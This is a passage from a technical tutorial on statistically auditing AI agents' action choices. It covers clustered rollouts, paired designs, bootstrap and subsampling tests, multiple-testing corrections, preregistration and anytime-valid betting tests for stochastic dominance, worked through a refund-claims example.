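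Agents that act in the same market are exposed to the same price movements, so their results are not independent. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* tested agents that build models to predict futures returns. In its standalone experiments, 96% of valid runs scored negative in the practice period, but 98% scored positive in all four of the later test rounds. An auditor with hundreds of runs from the practice period alone would have had many measurements of one unusual period. The paper also cites an estimate that ten agents built on the same language model have the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.68 under the design-effect formula.

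If the agents trade with each other, one agent's gain may be another's loss. Testing both actions in one market then exaggerates the difference between them, and the result may not hold once every agent uses the better action. The auditor should run each action in separate copies of the market and count each copy as one cluster.

Changes over time can bias the comparison as well as make it noisier. If she runs C on Monday and A on Friday, and the provider updates the model on Wednesday, the test compares two models as well as two actions. Alternating the actions in random order spreads such changes over both. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check that compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference. She could likewise compare C with itself across many batches. If her test finds a difference much more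 than 5% of the time, the rollouts have some dependence she has missed.

### Running both actions on the same tasks

Dependence between the two actions' results can help the auditor. If she runs both C and A on every task, a hard task lowers both results, and its difficulty partly cancels when she subtracts one from the other. *Design effect in multicenter studies* makes a similar point about medical trials, where clustering can reduce or increase power, depending on whether each centre treats patients from both groups.

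Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same action on one task, and r the correlation between a run of C and a run of A on one task. If both actions have about the same variance, the design effect for the gap between their CDFs is

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mr.

The table applies this to the refund comparison, with ten runs of each action per task and ρ = 0.3.

| Correlation between the actions, r | Design effect | Rollouts of each action | Tasks |
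|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 1,700 | 170 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1,240 | 124 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 780 | 78 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 320 | 32 |

In the last row, the true gap between the actions is the same on every task, so the paired differences vary only because of run-to-run noise, and pairing saves more than four-fifths of the rollouts. If C is much better on some tasks and worse on others, r is lower and the auditor saves less.

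This also explains some conflicting advice. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend spending a fixed budget on as many tasks as possible, while Wang finds that averaging repeated runs can greatly increase power. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate one agent's average score, where differences in difficulty between tasks matter a great deal. Wang compares two models on the same questions, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out and run-to-run noise is usually the larger source of variance. On the 164 coding questions of HumanEval, an unpaired comparison with one run per question can detect a difference of about 11 percentage points. Pairing the results and averaging repeated runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. For the same number of rollouts, new tasks are still at least as good as repeated runs, but repeated runs often take less work to set up.

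Wang's results come from correct-or-incorrect scores and models that tend to fail on the same questions. Two actions at the same decision, such as answering a ticket and passing it to a person, may fail on different tasks. An auditor should therefore estimate r from a pilot before counting on the savings.

### Using the task as the unit

The simplest remedy for repeated runs is to reduce each task to one number at every threshold. To test the null of non-dominance with both actions run on k tasks, the auditor takes these steps:

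1. For each task, she subtracts the share of C's runs that ended at or below z from the share of A's runs that did.
2. She averages these differences over the tasks and divides their standard deviation by √k to get the standard error.
3. She divides the average by the standard error to get t(z), repeats this at every threshold, and compares the smallest t with the critical value.

She doesn't need to estimate ρ or r, because the spread of the differences between tasks already includes their effects. Miller gives a more general formula for groups of unequal size that adds up the products of deviations within each group. On three question sets, his clustered standard errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the naive ones. The ratio of 1.88 is for MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and this ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28. All these formulas assume that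 the tasks are independent. Ten refund claims against the same airline may not be independent, in which case the airline is the cluster.

With one run of each action per task, only tasks where the two outcomes fall on opposite sides of z affect the gap. In the refund example, testing at the −50 threshold alone required 340 independent rollouts of each action for 80% power. If C lost money only on claims where A also lost, about 118 pairs would be enough.

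Davidson's follow-up to Davidson and Duclos adapts their bootstrap to pairs of dependent outcomes. Suppose that in 200 pairs, only A loses money in 14, only C loses money in 4, and both lose in 6. The method makes the two loss rates equal by reweighting the 14 and the 4 so that each group counts as 9. The other pairs keep their original weights. The auditor then draws whole pairs with these weights and recomputes the smallest t. At least one pair must favour A and at least one must favour C, because otherwise no positive weights can make the curves meet.

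### Resampling and shuffling tasks

To test the null of dominance, the auditor can bootstrap whole tasks. She draws k tasks with replacement and keeps every run of both actions from each. She then subtracts the original gaps and computes the p-value as in the ordinary bootstrap. Drawing individual rollouts instead would break up the clusters and make the results look too precise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions for this reason, because each question appears in several wordings. It also cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a one-sided test at the 5% level would reject a true null about 16% to 25% of the time.

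Another method is to shuffle the labels C and A among the runs within each task, recompute the largest excess of C's curve over A's, and repeat. This keeps the difficulty of each task fixed and works with any number of runs. It assumes that the two actions have the same distribution within each task, which is stronger than assuming they have the same distribution overall. Suppose that on half of all tasks C succeeds 90% of the time and A 50%, and that on the other half these rates are reversed, so the actions are equal overall. With ten runs of each action on ten randomly chosen tasks, this test would wrongly favour A about one time in five. Rejection is still valid evidence that the actions differ on the ten audited tasks, but not that they differ on tasks in general.

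To draw a conclusion about tasks in general, the auditor can swap the labels of all runs in a task together. This assumes that, on a random task, a gap of any given size is equally likely to favour either action. Neither form of shuffling suits the null of non-dominance, for the same reason that pooling the outcomes doesn't.

The auditor should shuffle action labels the same way she assigned the actions, so she needs to record how she assigned them. *AI-driven adaptive training for utility employees* reports a field experiment that assigned batches of employees to different training. The batch identifiers were no longer available, so the researchers shuffled labels within groups defined by company and job type, which only approximated the original assignment. An audit log should record the batch, environment copy, model version and judge for every rollout.

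### When there are few tasks

All of these methods become unreliable with few clusters, however many rollouts each contains. With four tasks and normally distributed differences, a t-test that uses 1.645 as its critical value rejects a true null about 10% of the time instead of 5%. The correct critical value, from the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, is 2.35. A test that swaps the labels of whole tasks has only 16 possible arrangements with four tasks, so its p-value can't fall below 1/16, or 0.0625. An audit on the four scientific tasks used by Wiedmann and colleagues therefore couldn't reach the 5% level with this test.

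The bootstrap can still be unreliable when there are few tasks. Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, warn that one common way of adapting it to clusters (here, tasks) is valid only when there are many clusters. With few, the redrawn samples repeat the same handful of results and tend to understate the uncertainty. The wild cluster bootstrap, a variant, keeps every task but multiplies its deviations by a random sign. *Can conditional cash transfers improve maternal health care?*, a study of a programme in El Salvador, cites simulations in which this method did not reject true null hypotheses too often with as few as 10 clusters. Those simulations concerned regression, so an auditor should check the method on simulated rollouts before using it to test dominance.

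### Rollouts that form a sequence

Tasks are not natural clusters when one agent handles a long stream of cases and remembers earlier ones. Suppose that at some threshold, the correlation between the scores of consecutive cases is 0.5, and that it halves with each further step between cases. The design effect for a long stream is then 1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ...) = 3.

A block bootstrap keeps neighbouring cases together. The auditor runs one stream with C and one with A on the same sequence of cases, and pairs the outcomes by position. She cuts the sequence into blocks of, say, 20 pairs, draws blocks at random with replacement and joins them until she has a sequence of the original length. She then proceeds as in the bootstrap of whole tasks. Blocks can overlap, but cases near the ends of the original sequence then appear in fewer blocks, so she has to give them less weight when she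 subtracts the original gap. The blocks must be long enough to contain most of the dependence and numerous enough to show how much results vary.

Linton and colleagues favour subsampling, which doesn't require the auditor to construct data that satisfy the null. For N pairs of outcomes in order, their test of dominance works as follows:

1. Compute the largest excess of C's CDF over A's in the full sequence and multiply it by √N.
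2. Choose a smaller length b, and compute the same statistic for every stretch of b consecutive pairs, multiplying by √b. There are N − b + 1 such stretches.
3. Take the 95th percentile of these values as the critical value, and reject dominance if the statistic from the full sequence is larger.

Each stretch is a genuine sample from the process, so it preserves the dependence over time and the correlation between the two actions. If C really dominates, the short stretches show roughly how large an excess can arise by chance. If it does not, the full statistic grows with √N and the critical value only with √b, so the test detects the violation given enough data. The method does not assume that the actions are interchangeable, an assumption that Linton and colleagues consider plainly false in many applications.

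Choosing b is the main practical difficulty. The theory requires only that b grow with N, but more slowly. Linton and colleagues tried many lengths, from 50 to 350 when N was 500, and combined the resulting critical values. In applications, they prefer to plot the p-value against b and check whether the p-value stays about the same over a reasonable range of b.

In simulations, the method worked reasonably well with samples above 500, but with 50 observations its rejection rate for true nulls was often too high. Most of the designs had independent observations, and the one with dependence used weak correlations, with both parameters set to 0.1. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about an agent whose memory strongly links one case to the next.

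Block methods and subsampling also assume that the process is stationary, meaning its behaviour doesn't change systematically over time, and that the dependence between cases fades quickly as they get further apart. An agent that keeps learning from its cases violates the first assumption, as does one whose provider replaces the model halfway through. The second fails if a single early entry in the agent's memory affects every later case. One long stream then can't show how much the results could have varied, so the auditor has to start several streams from scratch and compare them as whole clusters.

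## Testing many alternatives, metrics and contexts

An audit usually involves more than one dominance test. Suppose an auditor compares the chosen action with five alternatives on money recovered, speed and privacy, for each of 20 types of refund claim. She runs 5 × 3 × 20 = 300 tests. If every null hypothesis is true and she tests at the 5% level, she can expect up to 15 false findings on average.

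Whether an evaluator has to correct for running many tests depends on what she wants to claim. If the claim requires every test to reject its null hypothesis, extra tests only make a false claim less likely, so she can run each one at the ordinary 5% level. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. If the claim needs only one rejection among many, each extra test adds another chance of a mistake, so she needs a stricter critical value. This is called a union-intersection test.

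### Many thresholds

Even a single comparison of C with A covers many thresholds. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no correction for this, because its critical value applies to the largest gap at any threshold. The minimum-t test, which Davidson and Duclos describe as an intersection-union test, needs no correction either.

Separate tests at chosen thresholds need a correction for multiple testing. Goldman and Kaplan (2017), in *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values*, warn that testing many quantiles at the 5% level can find a difference between two identical distributions 30% of the time. Anderson (1996), in *Nonparametric Tests of Stochastic Dominance in Income Distributions*, proposed comparing two distributions over a set of intervals, using joint critical values from the studentized maximum modulus. This is the largest absolute value among several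 independent t values. For ten thresholds, the 5% critical value is about 2.80, compared with 1.96 for one.

*Stochastic Dominance Statistics for Risk Averters and Risk Seekers* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2012) cites advice to use between 6 and 15 thresholds. An auditor who uses too few can miss a violation between two of them, but the t values are far from independent when there are too many. Even at the 10th and 20th percentiles, their correlation is 0.67 when the two distributions are equal. Some researchers compute t at about a hundred points but keep the critical value for ten, which no longer guarantees the 5% limit. Bai and colleagues instead bootstrap the largest t over all thresholds.

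The standard advice for placing the thresholds, described in *Testing for Stochastic Dominance in Social Networks* (Doko Tchatoka, Garrard and Masson, 2016), is to make all the intervals equally likely, with at least five expected observations in each. With ten intervals, the lowest threshold is at the 10th percentile. A disaster that happens in 2% of rollouts would then be counted together with milder outcomes in the bottom interval, so an auditor should add a threshold just above the disasters.

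These tests also take equality of the two distributions as their null hypothesis, and rejecting it doesn't establish dominance. In the version Bai and colleagues describe, a significant lead at one threshold is enough to reject equality in favour of dominance. With 460 rollouts of each action, the risky variant leads the alternative with t values of 4.9 and 5.2 at the upper two thresholds, so it would pass even though it loses money more often. Also requiring that it not be significantly worse at any threshold wouldn't prevent this, because its t value at the lowest threshold is only −0.97.

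### Finding where two distributions differ

An auditor may want to know which outcomes an action improves. Goldman and Kaplan show that she can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to list every threshold where the scaled gap exceeds the critical value. The chance that this list contains any mistake, called the familywise error rate, is at most 5%. This is because mistakes can happen only at thresholds where the null is true, and the largest gap due to chance among those thresholds can't exceed the largest gap due to chance overall, which has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the critical value.

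This guarantee holds no matter which thresholds have a real difference. Suppose she instead declared a difference at every threshold whenever the overall test rejected. If the distributions differed only in their upper halves and the test detected this 80% of the time, she would also falsely report a difference in the lower halves 80% of the time.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov list often leaves out the tails. In an extreme example from Goldman and Kaplan, 5 of 20 observations are above a million, yet the test does not reject, at the 10% level, the null that outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their method gives every part of the distribution about the same chance of a false rejection. It draws a band around each sample CDF, with the width set by simulation, and reports a difference wherever the two bands don't overlap.

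They applied it to an experiment in which some door-to-door fundraisers received an unexpectedly high wage. With only 10 people on the normal wage and 13 on the higher one, the method found significant improvements at thresholds of 8 to 14 dollars and 21 to 26 dollars. The higher wage therefore made people more likely to raise at least, say, 10 dollars. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov list contained only the upper range. Both methods assume independent observations, so they don't suit repeated runs of the same tasks. For those runs, the auditor can bootstrap whole tasks and record the largest t in each resample.

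Controlling the familywise error rate also lets her choose the range for restricted dominance after seeing the data. The simplest way is Bonferroni's method, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Holm's method improves on it:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests.
2. If it is small enough, reject that null and compare the next p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests left.
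3. Continue until a p-value fails, and reject nothing after that.

Relaxing the limit is safe because it matters only after a rejection. If that rejection was a mistake, a familywise error has already happened, so further mistakes don't raise the familywise error rate.

In the refund example with 200 rollouts of each action, the p-values for the chosen action's lead at the three thresholds are 0.010, 0.018 and 0.028. Bonferroni's limit is 0.017, so only the smallest passes. Holm's limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass. With 140 rollouts, the smallest p-value is 0.026, so none pass under either method, and the range from 0 to 50 dollars that looked significant earlier is no longer significant.

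Wu and Kaplan (2026), in *Multiple Testing of Stochastic Monotonicity*, extend this approach to several groups at once. They tested whether health and life satisfaction in the United Kingdom improve with education by comparing neighbouring levels of education at every outcome level. They report an inner set of comparisons with strong evidence of improvement and an outer set of all comparisons without strong evidence against it. For life satisfaction, they found one significant violation, in which people without a high-school degree were more likely to be in the highest category than people with only that degree. An auditor could build the same two sets for combinations of context and threshold, and would need more rollouts for the comparisons in the outer set but not the inner one.

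### Many alternatives

With five alternatives, the auditor could make any of the claims in the table. The last column applies a Bonferroni correction where one is needed.

| Claim | Evidence required | Level for each test |
|---|---|---|
| C dominates every alternative | All five tests reject non-dominance | 5% |
| C dominates at least one alternative | Any test rejects non-dominance | 1% |
| C fails to dominate at least one alternative | Any test rejects dominance | 1% |
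| At least one alternative dominates C | Any test, with the roles reversed, rejects non-dominance | 1% |

The claim in the first row needs no correction, but it does need more rollouts. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, all five succeed only 33% of the time. Each test needs 96% power to guarantee 80% power overall, whatever the correlations. At a single threshold, that takes about 1.9 times as many rollouts as 80% power per test.

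For the other claims, Bonferroni's method is slightly too strict because all five comparisons use the same rollouts of C. If C happens to do unusually well in them, it looks good against every alternative. With equal numbers of rollouts and similar variances, any two comparisons have a correlation of about 0.5 at a given threshold. The joint critical value is then about 2.23, compared with Bonferroni's 2.33. Wu and Kaplan calculate such values by simulating normal variables with the correlations estimated from the data and taking the 95th percentile of their maximum.

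### Hypotheses about a whole set of options

Linton and colleagues consider all the options together and test the hypothesis that at least one dominates another. For every ordered pair, they find the largest amount by which the first option's CDF exceeds the second's, then take the smallest of these values. The hypothesis holds if that value is zero or less. The table gives the true values for the refund example at thresholds below 100 dollars.

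| Largest excess of this action's CDF | Over the alternative's | Over the chosen action's | Over the risky variant's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | – | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Chosen action | −0.05 | – | 0.05 |
| Risky variant | 0.02 | 0.07 | – |

The smallest value is −0.05, because the chosen action dominates the alternative. If that alternative were removed, the smallest value would be 0.05, and neither remaining action would dominate the other. Rejecting the null therefore means that dominance can't eliminate any option from the list. To reject it, the auditor needs evidence of a violation in every ordered pair, and six actions make 30 pairs. This is an intersection-union test across pairs, so she could also test each pair at the 5% level.

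The paper describes the null as one option dominating "the others", but under its formula the option only has to dominate one other. For the null that a particular option dominates all the others, the paper takes the minimum over the others, but it should take the maximum. In the second row of the table, the minimum is −0.05 and the maximum is 0.05, so the chosen action dominates one of the other two actions but not both.

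Bugni and colleagues test the joint null that C dominates A in every context on a short list fixed in advance. A rejection shows that C fails to dominate A in at least one context, which is a useful warning but doesn't identify which one.

### What 300 tests cost

If the auditor wants to report any of the 300 results on its own, Bonferroni's method lowers the level for each test to 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. The one-sided critical value rises from 1.645 to about 3.59. For 80% power at a single threshold, the sample has to grow by a factor of

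(3.59 + 0.842)² / (1.645 + 0.842)² ≈ 3.2.

At the lowest threshold in the refund example, this means about 1,080 rollouts of each action instead of 340. With six actions and 20 contexts, the total rises from about 41,000 rollouts to about 130,000. The three metrics don't add to this, because each rollout provides all three scores.

She can use a smaller correction if she decides which claims she needs. Suppose she wants a list of the contexts in which C dominates all five alternatives on all three metrics. Within a context, all 15 tests must reject, so the largest of the 15 p-values is the p-value for that context. She then corrects for only 20 contexts, and the critical value falls to 2.81.

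To certify C in all 20 contexts at once, she needs all 300 tests to reject, and she can use the critical value 1.645 for each without a correction. However, one unlucky result is enough to prevent certification, so to guarantee 80% power overall she would need about 1,300 rollouts of each action per context, more than with Bonferroni's method.

Another way to save rollouts is to combine the metrics. The 12 models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* form 66 pairs. Testing each of the eight metrics separately would take 528 comparisons, but testing a combined score takes only 66. The paper divides the significance level by the number of pairs, then ranks the models by counting their pairwise wins. Rioux and colleagues also control the familywise error rate over all pairs before they rank the models. This error rate covers the pairwise results but not the ranking. A model that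 beats three weak rivals can rank above one that beats two, even if the test between them did not show that either was better.

### Certifying an agent or screening for problems

Holm's method helps little when few of the 300 nulls are clearly false. Even after 100 rejections, its critical value is 3.48. An auditor looking for problems may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those she reports, an approach Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995. To keep the rate at or below 10%, she sorts the 300 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.10 × k/300, and reports the first k findings. If she reports every finding with a p-value of at most p, she should expect at most 300p false ones, and the rule keeps 300p at or below a tenth of the number reported.

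The table assumes that C fails to dominate in 30 of the 300 comparisons, that an uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting each failure, and that every true null is at its least favourable point. The figures are approximate averages.

| Method | Real problems found, out of 30 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level, no correction | 24 | 13.5 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 14 | 1.4 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
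| Bonferroni or Holm, 5% | 4 | 0.05 |

Controlling the false discovery rate is better for screening. Someone will investigate each finding, so one or two false alarms would waste only a little time, while Bonferroni's method would miss 26 of the 30 problems. If a missed problem could be serious and rollouts are easy to run, she might skip the correction and rerun all 37 or so suspicious comparisons.

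A certificate needs stricter control than the false discovery rate provides because people will rely on each statement in it. The false discovery rate is an average over the whole list, and the weakest findings are more likely to be false than the rest. A developer could also exploit this rate by adding bad alternatives. If C easily dominates 95 bad actions, the list can include about five false claims about serious competitors and still have a false discovery rate of 5%. Wu and Kaplan chose the familywise error rate for their method partly because its meaning is clear.

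The usual rule for the false discovery rate assumes that the tests are independent or positively correlated. Tests that share C's rollouts generally meet this condition, but metrics such as speed and care may be negatively correlated. A version valid under any dependence divides the level by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/300, or about 6.3, which removes much of the advantage.

A correction protects the principal from false assurance if the null is non-dominance, but it protects the agent from false accusation if the null is dominance. In the second case, it also makes real problems easier to miss. Bonferroni's method would lower the chance of detecting each of the 30 problems from 80% to about 14%. A developer could therefore try to hide a violation by asking the auditor to test hundreds of irrelevant contexts alongside the one that matters.

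### Choices made after seeing the data

These corrections account only for the tests the auditor reports. If she tries several analyses and reports the one that worked, the true error rate is higher than the stated one. Two orders of dominance, two ranges, two outcome measures and two rules for crashed rollouts make 16 possible analyses. If their results were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one falsely succeeded. In practice the analyses overlap, so the chance is lower, but it is hard to say by how much.

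Dominance tests offer many such choices. Linton and colleagues cover first-order, second-order and higher-order dominance, as well as a version for people who take risks with losses but avoid them with gains. Bai and colleagues add versions for people who seek risk. Goldman and Kaplan's method can concentrate its power on one part of the distribution, and they warn that users may be tempted to search for the setting that gives the most rejections. The result can also depend on the significance level. In data from 75 Indian villages, Doko Tchatoka and colleagues found that women's networks for lending money dominated men's at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

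Testing in a fixed sequence solves the problem when the auditor tests for both first-order and second-order dominance. She tests for second-order dominance first, and tests for first-order dominance only if C passes. She can use the 5% level for both tests and still keep the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. This is because a false finding requires an error in the first test if C has neither kind of dominance, and an error in the second if C has only second-order dominance.

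Choosing the toughest alternative after seeing the data is sometimes harmless. If she picks the one whose test against C has the largest p-value and still rejects non-dominance at the 5% level, all the other tests reject too, so the claim that C dominates every alternative is valid. She can't identify the toughest alternative by its mean, because one with a lower mean may have fewer disasters and be harder to dominate. If she instead picks the alternative that looks best and claims that it dominates C, she has to correct for all the alternatives she could have picked.

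The same problem arises if the auditor uses the data to choose which action to certify. When two actions are equally good, a one-sided 5% test of whichever did better will falsely declare it superior about 10% of the time, because either could have come first. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (2016) proves that simple procedures can correct for this with several common types of data. With success counts, for example, she can compare the leader with the runner-up in a two-tailed test. That result applies to a single quantity, such as a success rate, not whole CDFs. Testing the agent's own choice avoids the problem if the agent made it before she ran any rollouts.

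The most general remedy is to register the analysis before collecting the data. The plan should state the null hypothesis, the order of dominance, the thresholds, the outcome measure, the alternatives, the contexts, the correction for multiple testing, and how the auditor will score crashed rollouts. She should give a dated copy to someone outside the developer's company. Readers can then see that she made these choices without knowing which results they would produce, though the choices themselves may still be bad.

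If she doesn't know enough to write a plan, she can split the sample, explore one half freely, settle on a claim and test it on the other half. With 460 rollouts of each action, the test on the second half has 66% power at the lowest threshold in the refund example. Testing all 300 claims on the full sample with Bonferroni's method would give only 24%, so splitting is much better here, provided that the exploration leads her to the right claim. She has to keep all runs of a task in the same half, because otherwise a chance pattern in the first half could repeat in the second.

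An auditor often has an advantage over economists studying, say, incomes from 1999, because she can collect new data by running the agent again. She can use all her existing rollouts to choose a claim, then test it on new tasks. She should fix the size of the new sample in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good would raise the error rate again.

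## Monitoring an agent continuously

An auditor who monitors a deployed agent tests the results repeatedly, and each extra fixed-sample test adds another chance of rejecting a true null. Suppose C and A have the same distribution, and she tests one threshold after each of ten equal batches of rollouts, with a critical value of 1.645. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one in the ten tests is about 17%. If she never stops collecting data, a false alarm is certain, because the t value keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds any fixed limit. She will also eventually reject a true null of non-dominance and declare dominance if the two curves touch at one threshold and C is better everywhere else.

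She could divide the 5% level among several looks, but she would need to know how many in advance. Arnold and colleagues provide a test of the null hypothesis of dominance that lets her look after every rollout and stop whenever she likes.

### Betting against dominance

The test treats evidence as money. A forecaster claims that C ends at or below a threshold z no more often than A does. A sceptic starts with one dollar and bets against the claim each time a new pair of outcomes arrives. If the claim is true, she shouldn't expect to get rich, so a large fortune is evidence that it is false. The auditor plays the sceptic as follows:

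1. Before each pair, she chooses a share λ(z) of her money, between 0 and 1, to bet at each threshold. She also chooses weights w(z), adding up to 1, that divide her money among the thresholds. Both choices may depend on earlier pairs but not on the next one.
2. She runs C once and A once.
3. At each threshold, she computes the multiplier 1 + λ(z) × [1{C ≤ z} − 1{A ≤ z}]. It is 1 + λ(z) if only C ended at or below z, 1 − λ(z) if only A did, and 1 otherwise.
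4. She averages the multipliers using the weights, and multiplies her evidence by the result.
5. She rejects dominance if the evidence has reached 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. Otherwise she continues with the next pair.

The test needs an outcome of A for every outcome of C, so she has to either replay cases or assign actions at random and pair each case of C with a case of A.

### Why she can stop at any time

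If C dominates A, the expected multiplier at threshold z is 1 + λ(z) × [F_C(z) − F_A(z)], which is at most 1. The average over thresholds is then also at most 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow, whatever the bets are.

Suppose the auditor stops when the evidence first reaches 20, or after a million pairs if it never does. Because no round is in her favour, her expected evidence when she stops is at most 1. The evidence is never negative, so if it reached 20 more than 5% of the time, its expected value would be above 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. The same argument works for a billion pairs, and it doesn't depend on why she stops. Jean Ville proved this in 1939. Statisticians call a test with this guarantee anytime-valid. An e-process is a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time.

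Correlation between the two outcomes in a pair doesn't affect the guarantee, because the expected difference between their indicators is still F_C(z) − F_A(z). The auditor can therefore run both actions on the same refund claim. Dependence between pairs can affect the guarantee, because an earlier pair could then change the odds of a later bet. If she runs each claim several times, she can treat all the runs of one claim as a single round, replacing the two indicators with the shares of C's runs and of A's runs that ended at or below z. Arnold and colleagues suggest this version for outcomes that arrive in batches.

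### How long the risky variant would survive

The best bet makes the logarithm of the evidence grow as fast as possible on average. Let p be the probability that only C ends at or below z, and q the probability that only A does. The best bet is

λ = (p − q)/(p + q),

and the average growth per pair is p × ln(1 + λ) + q × ln(1 − λ).

If the auditor tests the false claim that the risky variant dominates the alternative, the variant is C. At the lowest threshold, the variant loses 50 dollars 12% of the time and the alternative does so 10% of the time. With independent pairs, p is 0.12 × 0.90 = 0.108 and q is 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.088. The best bet is 0.02/0.196, or about 0.10, and the log of the evidence grows by about 0.001 per pair. That log must reach ln 20, or about 3.0, so the auditor needs about 2,900 pairs on average.

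The table shows how quickly this falls if the variant loses money more often, while the alternative's loss rate stays at 10%.

| Variant's loss rate | Best bet | Growth in log evidence per pair | Pairs needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.10 | 0.001 | 2,900 |
| 15% | 0.23 | 0.006 | 520 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.020 | 150 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.063 | 50 |

By a rough calculation for the 12% case, half of all audits would finish within about 2,200 pairs and four-fifths within about 4,200. For the same 50% and 80% power, the fixed-sample test at that threshold alone needs about 1,300 and 3,000 rollouts of each action. Continuous monitoring needs more data because it lets the auditor stop at any time, but it also lets her find a severe problem early. If the variant lost money 30% of the time, she would usually know after about 50 pairs, without having to guess the size of the problem in advance.

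Correlation between the variant's losses and the alternative's doesn't make the test invalid, but it does affect how many pairs the auditor needs. If the alternative lost money only on claims where the variant also lost, q would be 0 and she could bet almost everything. Her evidence would double about once every 50 pairs and pass 20 at the fifth doubling, after about 250 pairs. If the two never lost on the same claim, she would need about 3,300 pairs.

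### Choosing the bets without knowing the answer

In practice she has to estimate p and q from earlier pairs. If only the variant lost money in 54 of the first 500 pairs and only the alternative did in 44, her next bet at the lowest threshold is (54 − 44)/98, or about 0.10. With so few pairs, the result could easily have been 0 or 0.20 by chance. Betting much more than twice the best amount is worse than not betting. With a bet of 0.5, the evidence against the variant's dominance would shrink by about 1.7% per pair, even though the claim of dominance is false. Arnold and colleagues also keep every bet slightly below 1, because losing a single bet of 1 would reduce the evidence at that threshold to zero for the round.

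She doesn't know which threshold to bet on, either. At 0 and 50 dollars the variant is clearly better than the alternative, so her estimated bets there soon fall to zero and the money she assigns to those thresholds goes unused. If she divides her money equally among the three thresholds in every round, she needs about 5,300 pairs instead of 2,900. She needs fewer if she keeps three separate accounts and averages their balances. The account at the lowest threshold then has to reach 60 for the average to reach 20, which takes about 4,000 pairs. Arnold and colleagues recommend a third approach, which shifts the weights exponentially towards the thresholds where C has looked worst so far, relative to the noise.

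Testing second-order dominance also requires assuming a known worst outcome, a. The test replaces the difference between the two indicators with the difference between the two shortfalls below z, divided by z − a to keep it between −1 and 1. In the refund example, the shortfall below 0 dollars is either 50 dollars or zero, so the evidence against the variant grows exactly as before. If an agent has access to a company's bank account, the auditor may not be able to name a worst outcome, and she would then have to assume something about how rare very large losses are.

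### What the simulations found

Arnold and colleagues compared their test with classical ones on simulated data. A's outcomes were uniform between 0 and 1. C had the same distribution above 0.2, but its outcome was exactly 0 in 10% of cases, much like an agent that occasionally returns nothing, so C did not dominate A. The researchers checked every test continuously at the 5% level and recorded when it first rejected.

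The betting test took 116.7 observations on average to reject. The fastest classical test, the subsampling test by Linton, Maasoumi and Whang, took 126.0, and the classical tests rejected very late more often. Even this comparison favors the classical tests, because when the two distributions were identical, their false alarm rates under monitoring soon passed 5% and kept rising, while the betting test's rate stayed below 5%.

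An auditor who knew that the violation was at 0 could have staked nearly everything there, doubled her money each time C produced a 0, and finished in about 50 pairs. Having to learn where and how much to bet more than doubled that number on average. The estimate of 2,900 pairs for the risky variant is therefore optimistic, because it assumes that she already knows the best bet.

Older sequential methods are much slower. Some draw a band around each sample CDF that contains the true curve at all times with a stated probability, and reject when the bands separate in the wrong direction. In a second set of simulations in the same setting, the betting test needed about 110 observations and the band methods needed between 390 and 3,800. Darling and Robbins's 1968 test compares the largest gap between the sample curves with a boundary that depends only on the number of pairs. After 460 pairs,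 the gap must exceed 0.17, while a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test run once requires 0.08. An observed violation of 0.02, like the risky variant's, would take about 58,000 pairs to cross the boundary.

The choice of thresholds can matter more than the choice of bets. In another simulation, the researchers placed the initial thresholds in a region where C was not worse than A. The version of the test that kept those thresholds never gathered any evidence. The versions that moved them to quantiles of the observed data after 50 pairs did almost as well as if they had started with well-placed thresholds. When only a few outcomes are possible, as in the refund example, the auditor can use all of them as thresholds.

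Arnold and colleagues also applied the test to real data with graded outcomes. Baseball managers believe that batters do better when they face the same pitcher for the third time in a game. The data were 849 pairs of first and third encounters with the pitcher Blake Snell, with five possible outcomes from an out to a home run. The null was that the batters' first-encounter results dominated their third-encounter results. The evidence against it passed 100 after about 500 pairs. In the 2020 World Series, Snell's manager took him out before the third encounter. At the end of that regular season, the evidence stood at 17.41, which favours the decision but is below the 20 required to reject the null at the 5% level.

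The baseball pairs leave out the games in which the pitcher was already doing badly, because a third encounter happens only if the manager leaves him in. An auditor has the same problem if a human supervisor interrupts an agent's worst runs.

### Establishing dominance sequentially

Rejecting the null of non-dominance is harder than rejecting the null of dominance, both under continuous monitoring and with a fixed sample. Arnold and colleagues prove that no single e-variable, the building block of these tests, can gain evidence against the null of non-dominance in every case where dominance holds.

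This is because mixing two cases of non-dominance can produce dominance. In the earlier example, C dominated A in the pooled data but in neither context. The null is true in both contexts, so a valid multiplier must have an expected value of at most 1 in each. Its expected value in the pooled data is the average of those two values, so it is also at most 1, and the evidence can't grow even though C dominates A in the pooled data.

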